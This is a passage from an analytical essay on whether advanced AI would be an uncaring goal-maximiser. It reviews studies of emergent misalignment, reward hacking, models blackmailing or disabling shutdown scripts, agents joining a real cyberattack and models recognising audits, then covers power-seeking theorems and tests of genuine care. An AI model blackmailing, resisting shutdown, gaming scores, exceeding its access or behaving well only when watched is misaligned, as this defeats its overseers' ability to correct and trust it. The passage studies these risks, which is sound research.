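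Researchers tested several models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, mostly with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were much less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. The pattern is therefore not fully explained by harder questions taking longer.

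Model size had a less regular effect. In one family of models, larger versions made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to copy an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

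Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction goes well beyond their experiments. A wrong answer to a chemistry question is weak evidence about a model's goals, since a paperclipper that didn't know the chemistry would also have to guess. The tasks also had clear right answers that matched what people wanted, whereas people who expect paperclippers worry about training that rewards the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias could come to dominate in that case.

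They also suggest that the incoherence arises because almost none of the possible systems of this kind optimise for a fixed goal. This counting argument has the same weakness as the one about schemers.

Larger models can have more consistent preferences and still fail erratically on hard tasks. A model may consistently prefer one outcome but make different mistakes each time it tries to bring it about. Neither study shows whether a model that became good at long tasks would pursue goals that people want it to pursue.

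### Bad advice and stock villains

Some of the clearest evidence about character comes from fine-tuning, extra training that adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes. The models then also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general bad conduct "emergent misalignment". The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

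In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to someone who needed money quickly.

How often narrow fine-tuning causes broader misalignment depends on the model, the training examples and the questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned models on medical, financial or sports material and collected 1,344 answers from each to questions on other subjects. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8 per cent for the medical model, 34.5 per cent for the financial model and 27.3 per cent for the sports model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model that had given aligned answers more than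 95 per cent of the time gave misaligned ones more than 40 per cent of the time after training on wrong advice, most often when the question concerned safety and harm. The effect is also easy to dilute. When *Activation Oracles* (2025) made half of the training examples ordinary conversation, only one of its six models became significantly misaligned, in about 18 per cent of its answers.

These models are a poor match for an indifferent optimiser. Their answers express ill will, which suggests a negative w in the formula U = P + wH. They behave more as if they had adopted the role of a villain. An agent that wanted only paperclips would gain nothing by recommending bank robbery to strangers, and it would risk being detected.

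Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that fits this description. They identified it by comparing the model's activity before and after the bad training, and called it a "toxic persona" feature. It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while weakening it in the misaligned models improved their behaviour. Some models' written reasoning included mentions of playing a "bad boy". Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the effect of the insecure code.

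Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. A score carries very little information, so they think the training drew on a villainous character already present in the model. An imitator would have many such characters. The alien-maximiser picture doesn't explain why training on bad advice about cars would bring out a stock villain, or why training on a couple of hundred harmless examples would suppress it.

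Experiments on blackmail support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews a study in which Anthropic had 16 models from several developers handle email for an invented company. In one scenario the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and several models threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had removed the milder options, and they had not seen such behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic later trained Claude on principles of AI safety and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the rate of blackmail in its test fell from 65 to 19 per cent. It is easier to see why stories would change the character an imitator plays than why they would change what an alien maximiser wants.

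### Cheating for a score

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, such as by writing a program that quits before the tests can fail it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that it can arise in otherwise well-behaved models whenever rewards are imperfect and the pressure to score is strong enough. This is the most direct evidence for the score-seeker, which is a mundane kind of indifferent optimiser.

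In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that allowed cheating. Models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave in other ways: they sabotaged AI safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and faked agreement with their training. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with the open model Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. They then put it in invented situations, including one in which it could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than models that had not.

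Jose and Stastny then changed the instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but afterwards they behaved about as well as models that never had. The score-seeker picture cannot easily explain this, because cheating earned the same points with or without permission. Permission does matter to character, since someone who looks up the answers in an open-book exam isn't a cheat. (The evidence is not unanimous. Golechha and colleagues tried the same remedy on other models and measured no benefit.)

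A further experiment is difficult to explain if the model is imitating a character. Before their model learned to reward hack, Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. If it were imitating a character who sincerely thought reward hacking was harmless, it should have continued to behave well while doing it. But once it learned to reward hack, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between reward hacking and bad conduct.

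This result also weakens the evidence from forced choices. Training changed the opinions the model expressed, but the model did not respond to later training as someone who held those opinions would. Mazeika and colleagues may likewise have measured opinions that have little effect on what a model does.

When Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. This is closer to how a model seeking a high score would behave, since it can raise its score by deceiving the people who check its work but not by unrelated misbehaviour such as insulting strangers.

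Chin describes a similar result from the research group Palisade, which gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered with the program in 7 of 100. A maximiser determined to survive should not have obeyed that instruction so readily. But imitation alone doesn't explain the result either, because Claude and Gemini models, which also learned from human writing, nearly always complied in the same test. Palisade suggests that training on maths and coding may have rewarded some models for getting round obstacles to the answer.

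In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, and that they recognised the attack as unethical but joined partly to help their peers.

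We would expect score-seekers to be interested in the scorer. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which an agent that wanted only its own high score would not do. Loyalty to one's own side at an outsider's expense is a common human motive, and the agents may have learned it from people. The hot-mess account also fits badly, because the agents worked together over several days. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, had only six days at OpenAI and inferred motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may omit some motives.

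### How much good conduct proves

The newest models behave well in most tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model, released in September, had the best results so far on the company's automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. It was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its instructions or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

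Three weeks earlier, however, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised that rating from "very low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models, told that they were in a simulation, gained access to real outside systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. If the models believed that they were in a simulation, these incidents are weak evidence about whether they would knowingly harm anyone.

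Anthropic has also looked for something like the alien maximiser. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model has "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says it is very unlikely that later models have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected. Anthropic has an interest in reaching these conclusions, but nothing in the experiments described here contradicts them.

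More capable planners are different, partly because they may recognise a test. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 per cent of systems have a hidden bad goal, and that a system without one passes an audit 99 per cent of the time. If systems with a bad goal cannot recognise the audit and pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a bad goal from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If they recognise it and pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.6 per cent. The problem itself is real. Chin notes that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

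Developers also train away the faults they find, so a clean result on a familiar test may mean only that they have fixed that particular fault. Recent Claude models almost never resort to blackmail in the original test, but Chin reports that Anthropic has since found other faults in simulated high-stakes work, such as secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud.

The imitator picture best explains the good conduct of today's models, but it is also a further reason for caution. If models behave well because they play decent characters, their record is evidence of how such characters behave. Byrnes expects superintelligence to get its abilities from planning instead, and a planner's conduct would depend on its goals. The closest we have to evidence about such planners comes from models under strong pressure to score well on long tasks, and these have behaved worse than models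 in ordinary conversation.

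## Instrumental convergence: how indifference becomes harm

The planner in the workshop repaired its bending machine first, whether it wanted paperclips or splints, because a working machine helps with both. More wire would also help with both. If the nearest wire holds up the lifts in a hospital, a planner that values only paperclips has no objection to taking it, even though it has no wish to harm the patients. The fourth premise of the case for expecting paperclippers is that a capable agent with nearly any goal will take what others need if it does not care about them.

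### Survival, fixed goals and resources

Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He predicted that a chess-playing robot, unless its makers took special precautions, would resist shutdown, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this without being programmed to, because it can't win games while it is off, copies make it harder to stop, and extra computers let it examine more moves. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes Omohundro's description of such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

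In 2012 Bostrom listed five things that would help agents with a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping their present goals, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

Survival is the simplest case. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A coffee robot doesn't need to fear death to get out of the way of a lorry. It protects itself, as it protects the cup, because otherwise it couldn't deliver the coffee.

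The robot also has a reason to keep its goal, just as the paperclip maximiser had a reason not to take up stamp collecting. Philosophers disagree about whether agents have such a reason. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means without preserving its goals. But in *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even agents with random desires lean towards preserving them.

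The pursuit of resources can bring an indifferent agent into conflict with people. Gallow quotes Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi. More computers would give it more digits, so it has a reason to acquire matter and energy without limit. Human beings are both a resource and a threat to it, because they are made of matter, occupy land, use power stations, and might switch it off.

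Penalising a system for seeking power has the same weakness as punishing it for lying. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, the system might learn to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is looking.

### One room or three

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of this argument. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with some reward, and always follows a policy that earns the most reward possible.

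Suppose a machine has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where it must stay for ever. The right door leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the machine can choose any of them and stay there. It cares only about where it ends up. We know nothing else about its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four rooms, independently and from the same continuous distribution. The chance of a tie is zero, so exactly one room is best, and each room has the same chance of being that one. The right door is the better choice whenever the best room is behind it:

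P(right door is optimal) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4

If the room on the left stands for being switched off, and 999 rooms on the right stand for things the machine could do while running, the same reasoning gives a 99.9 per cent chance that the machine will prefer to keep running.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position, roughly, as the best reward the agent can get from there, averaged over the goals it might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n rooms is worth n/(n + 1) on average. The left door therefore gives the machine a power of 1/2 and the right door gives it 3/4.

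The general theorem holds even when the rewards are not independent. We can assign any four different numbers, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, to the four rooms in 24 ways. The largest number is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18, so three-quarters of the arrangements favour the right door. Turner and colleagues prove that when the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind another, at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the action with more options as favour the other. This is what they mean when they write that "most" goals make it optimal to seek power.

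A forecast also requires assuming that every arrangement is equally likely, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others. Counting goals raised the same problem. If developers reliably train a machine to want the room on the left, it will go left no matter how many rooms are on the right.

The theorem also covers only perfect optimisers that can see everything relevant in their surroundings, which no real system can. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to many less idealised decision procedures, provided they can be pointed at different goals. But in May 2023 Turner added a note to his earlier essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He had come to think it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

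### Keeping options open without hurting anyone

Keeping options open sometimes favours leaving things alone rather than harming people. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. The robot will tend not to break the vase at once, because it can break an intact vase later but cannot restore a broken one. An agent that wanted to keep its options open might similarly spare people, since it can't deal with them once they are gone.

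One agent's power doesn't necessarily reduce anyone else's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines some friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them asked for something else, the others would agree. Each can get any pizza she asks for, so each has absolute power over the order, and nobody has lost anything. But if they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one person gets the pizza she wants only if the others can't stop her.

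Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking power in their sense takes power away from anyone else. Their theorems therefore do not show that an agent that keeps its options open will harm others. That depends on whether the agent and other people need the same things.

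### What random desires favour

Gallow objects to an earlier step, the inference from "this would help" to "the agent will pursue it". Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. He also imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to accumulate resources or improve its own mind, you would wait longer for the milk.

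He then grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices they would favour. In a single choice between two acts, the desires are no more likely to favour one than the other. He finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, preserving desires, and acts that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such.

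The bias against leaving things to chance shows how weak such an effect can be. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, a coin toss between B and C, or a coin toss between D and E. We draw the value of each outcome independently from the same bell curve. A coin toss averages two values, so it is less likely than a certain outcome to be extremely good or extremely bad. The certain outcome is therefore the best of the three options about 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for each coin toss, so one of the coin tosses is still best nearly two-thirds of the time.

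The bias towards having more choices later is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards power in the ordinary sense. He points out that a longer menu takes longer to read, and that having more options than everyone else can provoke resentment and competition. He concludes that the three biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

A defender can reply that random desires are a poor model of the goals that worry people. If every complete history of the world gets its own independent value, two histories that differ by one paperclip may have completely unrelated values, so an agent with such desires has no general use for steel. But paperclips, digits of pi and profits are regular goals, in which more is always better, and extra resources serve them unless getting the resources sets the goal back more than having them helps. This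 reply works, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that we can predict what an agent will do *whatever* it wants.

Clark has another reply, which needs no assumption about how goals are distributed. If a goal takes time to achieve, any chance that people will intervene first lowers the agent's expected success. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will stop a machine before it starts, and otherwise it will make 100 tonnes of paperclips. Its expected output is 90 tonnes, so removing the threat would add up to 10 tonnes. But if trying to disable its overseers has a 20 per cent chance of getting it switched off, its expected output from trying is only 80 tonnes, and it does better to leave them alone.

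Clark concedes that you can't predict what a machine will do if you know the direction of an incentive but not its size. The machine might also reduce the chance of intervention by behaving well, making itself indispensable or influencing the people in charge. He exempts an agent that thinks its overseers may be correcting its mistakes, because such an agent has a reason to want them there.

### A shield or a lever

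Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He assumes that we know almost nothing about an agent's final goals, and he measures its power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes, rather than by the number of states it can reach.

If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description. A machine that stays switched on can still do nothing, which has about the same result as being switched off, and it can do other things too. If a resource widens an agent's abilities in every direction, as money, energy and computing power nearly do, an agent with almost any goal will strictly prefer to have it, and will give something up or take some risk to get it.

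Most real choices involve giving up one ability to get another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and a machine can have one of two devices. A shield lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. A lever lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. Which device it wants depends on how easily it is satisfied:

| The machine's goal | Expected value with the shield | Expected value with the lever |
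|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are fine (1) and one is terrible (0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is wonderful (1) and three are worthless (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney uses pairs of positions like these to prove that no complete ranking by power can predict which position an agent with unknown goals is likelier to choose. Where a ranking doesn't compare two positions, instrumental convergence doesn't predict which one the agent will favour.

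The best reply is that both machines would rather have both devices. They disagree only about which kind of power to give up, and a strong enough agent doesn't have to give up either. Tarsney largely accepts this. In his model, an agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome for certain, so no agent would do better with anything else. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more informative about AIs that have a good chance of gaining such power, and much less so about AIs in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for it and pursuing power is risky.

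Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But that figure would need support from evidence about real systems, and he acknowledges giving no argument that their goals will be anything like random.

### Wanting money and robbing a bank

Even an agent that seeks power may stop well short of catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Predicting catastrophe requires showing that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity. He examines the leading defences of this strong claim and concludes that none establishes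 it.

One defence is that developers will build AIs with the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that wrong goals are not enough, since a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have them too. For the defence to work, systems must care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else so much that it outweighs that concern. He doubts that training will produce errors that large in systems that understand morality as well as language models do. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up its research. This suggests that the model could identify the decent answer, but it is only weak evidence about what a powerful planner would do.

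Thorstad objects to the theorems because rearranging an agent's values doesn't tell us how the agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these numbers, 18 would make a crime his favourite option, the same three-quarters as with the rooms. But that fraction doesn't measure how likely he is to commit a crime, and adding further crimes to the list would raise it without making him more dangerous.

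He also shows how to reverse the result by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. In the example with two doors, dividing the left room into nine cubicles would make the left door optimal with probability 9/12. If agents really would enter Dreamland, developers can easily make them safe. If agents would instead see that the cubicles are all much the same, counting states was a bad way to predict that they would avoid shutdown.

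Tarsney's approach partly answers this, because it doesn't count states. A machine that can enter Dreamland whenever it likes loses nothing by staying outside for now, however many cubicles there are. His approach doesn't answer the point about the old lady, though, because it also treats the agent's goals as random.

The strongest reply to the bank example is that Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank because he cares about other people. A paperclipper does not care about them, so only the risk and effort would deter it. This reply defends the fourth premise, which is about agents without care, but it does not show that most intelligent agents will lack care, which depends on training. It also does not show that every agent without care would want the money, since the agent fetching milk has no use for it.

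### When an indifferent agent takes what others need

An indifferent agent is most dangerous when more resources always serve its goal. A paperclip maximiser can always use another tonne of steel, but an agent whose goal is to deliver milk has no use for it once the milk is on the doorstep. Goals with a limit are safer, though not perfectly safe. An agent that wants exactly ten paperclips might use extra resources to check that it has ten, but raising its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent is worth so little that a small risk or other drawback would deter it.

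It also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose a machine in a valley can either make one tonne of paperclips a year on its own land, or spend five years clearing the village next door, making nothing, and then produce ten tonnes a year. Leaving the village alone yields more over five years (five tonnes against none), but clearing it yields more over ten (fifty tonnes against ten). The theorem about the two doors also depends on how far ahead the machine looks. If the corridor has a random reward of its own, a machine that counts only the reward from its next step compares the corridor with the room on the left, and the chance that it prefers the right door falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

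Finally, the agent must be powerful enough to do better by taking than by trading. Suppose the villagers own 100 tonnes of steel and would sell the machine 40 in return for work that takes it almost no effort. It could instead try to seize all 100 tonnes, but it would be destroyed if it failed. Ignoring any later dealings, it should attack only if its chance of winning is above 40 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance, it expects 10 tonnes from an attack, so it trades. With a 95 per cent chance, it expects 95 tonnes, so it attacks, even though its attitude to the villagers has not changed.

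## Care for others and merely instrumental regard

An agent cares about others if it gives them weight for their own sake, as a positive w does in the formula U = P + wH. Instrumental regard is good treatment that lasts only while it serves the agent's other goals, and an agent with w = 0 can show a great deal of it. The machine that trades with the villagers when it would probably lose a fight, and attacks them when it would probably win, does not care about them at either time.

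Such an agent usually has one of four reasons to behave well. Trading may be the easiest way for the machine to get the villagers' steel. A reputation for fair dealing may help it with the next village, where people will hear how it treated this one. It may expect the villagers to fight back if mistreated. Or they may be useful to it, perhaps because they mend the road its lorries use.

### Welfare, wishes and boundaries

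Care can also take different forms. Suppose an old man lives alone in a cold house with a leaking roof, and he wants to stay there. A neighbour who cares only about his welfare might move him to a warm flat against his will, if she is sure he will be happier. One who cares only about his wishes would mend the roof, and also fetch him cigarettes if he asked. One who cares only about respecting the boundaries of his body, house and money would do nothing without his permission, and might let him freeze.

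Most decent people care about all three and argue about which should take priority when they conflict. An AI need not weigh them the same way, so we could know that it "cares about people" without knowing whether it would move them, obey them or leave them alone.

### When good treatment stops paying

To tell care from instrumental regard, we have to see what an agent does when treating others well no longer serves its other goals. Immanuel Kant gave the example of a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else because honesty is good for business.

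Suppose a tourist who will never come back hands a shopkeeper £5 too much. If the shopkeeper keeps it and somebody notices, he will lose £200 of trade. A shopkeeper who cares only about profit returns the money when the chance of discovery is above 2.5 per cent, since 0.025 × £200 = £5. He returns it on a busy Saturday, when the chance is higher than that, but keeps it on a quiet Tuesday, when the chance is 1 per cent and he expects to lose only £2. A shopkeeper who minds the tourist's loss as much as his own returns the money on both days, so the two behave differently only on Tuesday.

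A patient schemer can behave well for years. A nephew might visit his rich aunt every Sunday only because he hopes to inherit her house. If one in ten attentive nephews is a schemer, and both kinds always visit, then after a thousand Sundays the chance that he is a schemer is still one in ten. The aunt would learn something if she gave him the house now and saw whether he came the next week. She could also pretend to have given it to him, but a careful schemer would keep visiting until he had seen the deeds. The test works only if the agent *believes* that good behaviour no longer benefits it.

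A newly dominant AI could lose all four reasons for instrumental regard at about the same time. It would no longer need people to run the power stations, because its robots could do the work, and nobody could switch it off any more. How it then treated people would be very good evidence of whether it had ever cared about them, but the evidence would come too late for them to protect themselves. It would also be imperfect, because an AI that suspected it was in a simulation would still have a selfish reason to behave well.

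Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* recounts an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine himself in this position, trapped in a computer by very slow-moving aliens and disliking how they ran their society. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter them all on his way out, and Fridman eventually agreed.

### Testing people for altruism

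Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether human beings care about others for their own sake. Thomas Hobbes thought that nobody gives anything without expecting some good for himself. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual definition of altruism, citing the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, among others. Altruism in this sense requires an *ultimate* desire for another person's well-being, meaning a desire for it as a final goal. A woman who wants her friend to recover only because she misses their tennis games does not have such a desire.

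Biologists call an organism altruistic if it lowers its own fitness (roughly, the number of descendants it will have) and raises another's, which even an organism without a mind can do. A mother who loves her child for his own sake is an altruist in the philosophers' sense but usually not in the biologists', because helping the child spreads her own genes. Evolutionary theory therefore doesn't settle whether people care about each other. Sober and Wilson argued that evolution makes psychological altruism likely, but according to *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, Stich found three of their four arguments unconvincing and thought that recent cognitive science had weakened the fourth.

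The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to settle the matter by experiment. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) defend the hypothesis that empathy, meaning feeling for someone in need, produces a desire whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person. The obvious rival hypothesis is that people find it unpleasant to see someone suffer, and help in order to stop feeling bad themselves.

In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Batson and his colleagues had 44 female students watch what they believed was live television of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. It was a recording, and Elaine was an actor. After her second trial, she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the assistant wondered aloud whether the observer might take her place.

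The experimenters told some students that they could go home if they declined, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. They also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her values and interests either closely matched the student's own, which was meant to produce empathy, or were very different.

If people help only to relieve their own discomfort, students who feel for Elaine should leave when leaving is easy. If they want *her* to stop suffering, they should help even then, because going home won't end her suffering. The students who felt for her did help, even when they could easily leave. A reader of *Not for the Sake of Selfishness Alone*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the figures for easy escape: 18 per cent of students took Elaine's place when she seemed unlike them, and 91 per cent when she seemed similar. With 44 students in four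 conditions, those figures probably come from tiny groups, two out of eleven and ten out of eleven. The reader also found the result distressing, since it suggests that many people will let a stranger suffer because she has different hobbies.

Batson and his colleagues ran several more experiments of this kind and nearly always found the same pattern. In the one exception, they warned students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those who felt for the victim tended to leave if they could. These students may still have cared about her, but not enough to stay, so failing the test does not prove that someone does not care at all.

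Passing this test doesn't prove care either. The students may have helped because they expected memories of Elaine's suffering to haunt them if they left without helping. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 and found that empathy was still associated with helping when people thought the memory would be fairly easy to escape. The students may also have helped because they feared that others would think badly of them. In another experiment, students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and could then offer to spend time with her. Those who had tried to imagine her feelings offered more time, even when sealed envelopes seemed to guarantee that nobody would learn of a refusal.

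But Doris and colleagues point out that nobody has ruled out a fear of divine punishment, since a sealed envelope doesn't hide anything from God. People might also help out of an ultimate desire to obey a moral principle or a custom, which is neither selfish nor altruistic, or from habit, because others rewarded them for it in the past. A 2018 study of 680 people confirmed the link between empathy and helping but could not settle which of these motives explains it. Doris and colleagues conclude that Batson has made a serious case for altruism but not a conclusive one.

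Habit makes it especially hard to test whether an AI cares about others. Training rewards an AI for helping, so it might keep helping for a while after the rewards stop, without caring about anybody. Developers have some advantages over Batson, since they can run the same system thousands of times and look at its internal activity. But they lose some of that advantage if the system is better than a student at spotting a staged experiment.

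### Caring about good outcomes and being nice

Even an agent with an ultimate desire for welfare may be dangerous to the people who already exist. Carlsmith's example is the form of utilitarianism that says we should maximise total pleasure. Human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently, so a utilitarian with enough power might produce more by converting them into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

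Suppose a village of 100 people has a total welfare of 1,000, and the same land and energy could support hedonium with a welfare of 50,000. The utilitarian counts the loss of the villagers in full and still comes out 49,000 ahead. A paperclipper would not count their loss at all, but the villagers would be just as dead. Adding a rule against killing may not save them, because many such rules make an exception when enough is at stake, and here the stakes can be as large as the supply of matter. (Carlsmith presents this as a problem in theory, and whether such a utilitarian counts as a paperclipper is a further question.)

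The formula U = P + wH hides this problem because it doesn't specify whether H measures the welfare of these particular people or the total welfare of whoever ends up existing. Only the first version of H gives an agent a reason to keep the people who already exist.

Carlsmith thinks niceness is different from wanting the universe to contain the best kind of stuff. A nice agent responds directly to what others want. If aliens don't want to die, that is in itself a reason not to kill them, though other reasons might outweigh it. He thinks a nice agent should also help others on their own terms when this takes little effort or few resources, and should not enslave or oppress them. He suggests we try to be agents whom aliens would not dread if they found they were about to create us.

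Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism, the view that we should give everyone's wishes equal weight and act on the total. He does so because of possible people, paperclippers and, above all, sadists. Preference utilitarianism appeals to people who don't want to impose their own will on the world.

Possible people are a problem because an agent that wants to satisfy as many wishes as possible could create billions of beings who want something very easy, such as hearing a bell ring, and neglect everyone else. If it counts only the wishes of people who already exist, it can ignore the wishes of everyone its actions will bring into existence. Paperclippers are a problem because, if there were enough of them, their wishes would outweigh everybody else's and the agent would have to fill the world with paperclips. If there were enough sadists, the agent could have to allow torture, which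 is worse than waste. If a thousand sadists each gain 2 units from watching someone suffer, and the victim loses 1,000, the torture raises the total by 1,000 units. Most people would say that the sadists' enjoyment should not count in favour of the torture at all.

Carlsmith keeps the idea that other people's wishes matter, and adds respect for boundaries. He uses the term "meddling preference" for a wish about how others use things that are properly theirs. Someone who spends his own money on stamps, noise music or warehouses full of paperclips may be wasting it, but in a liberal society that is his business. Carlsmith imagines Fridman waking up among peaceful aliens who do not suffer and who spend everything they have on paperclips. Fridman would much prefer a world with more fun in it, but Carlsmith thinks he should mostly leave the aliens alone.

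Carlsmith also notices that Yudkowsky, when urging Fridman to take over the alien world, appeals to the aliens' equivalent of factory farming, not to their dull use of resources. Humans who think about overriding others usually look for a victim to rescue, but an optimiser whose only goal is a better arrangement of matter doesn't need a victim. Carlsmith agrees that people may cross a boundary to stop someone torturing a child behind it.

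He admits that it is difficult to decide where the boundaries lie. One critic of his essay pointed out that a new block of flats may take a neighbour's sunlight, and that parents control what their children eat and make them go to school. The critic also worried that someone could claim protection for an enormous territory by producing endless copies of the simplest creature that has boundaries. These objections show that respecting boundaries takes a good deal of judgement about what belongs to whom, but not that an agent would be better off without such respect. The people living near a powerful agent have an obvious interest in it having some respect for boundaries.

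### Where human kindness came from

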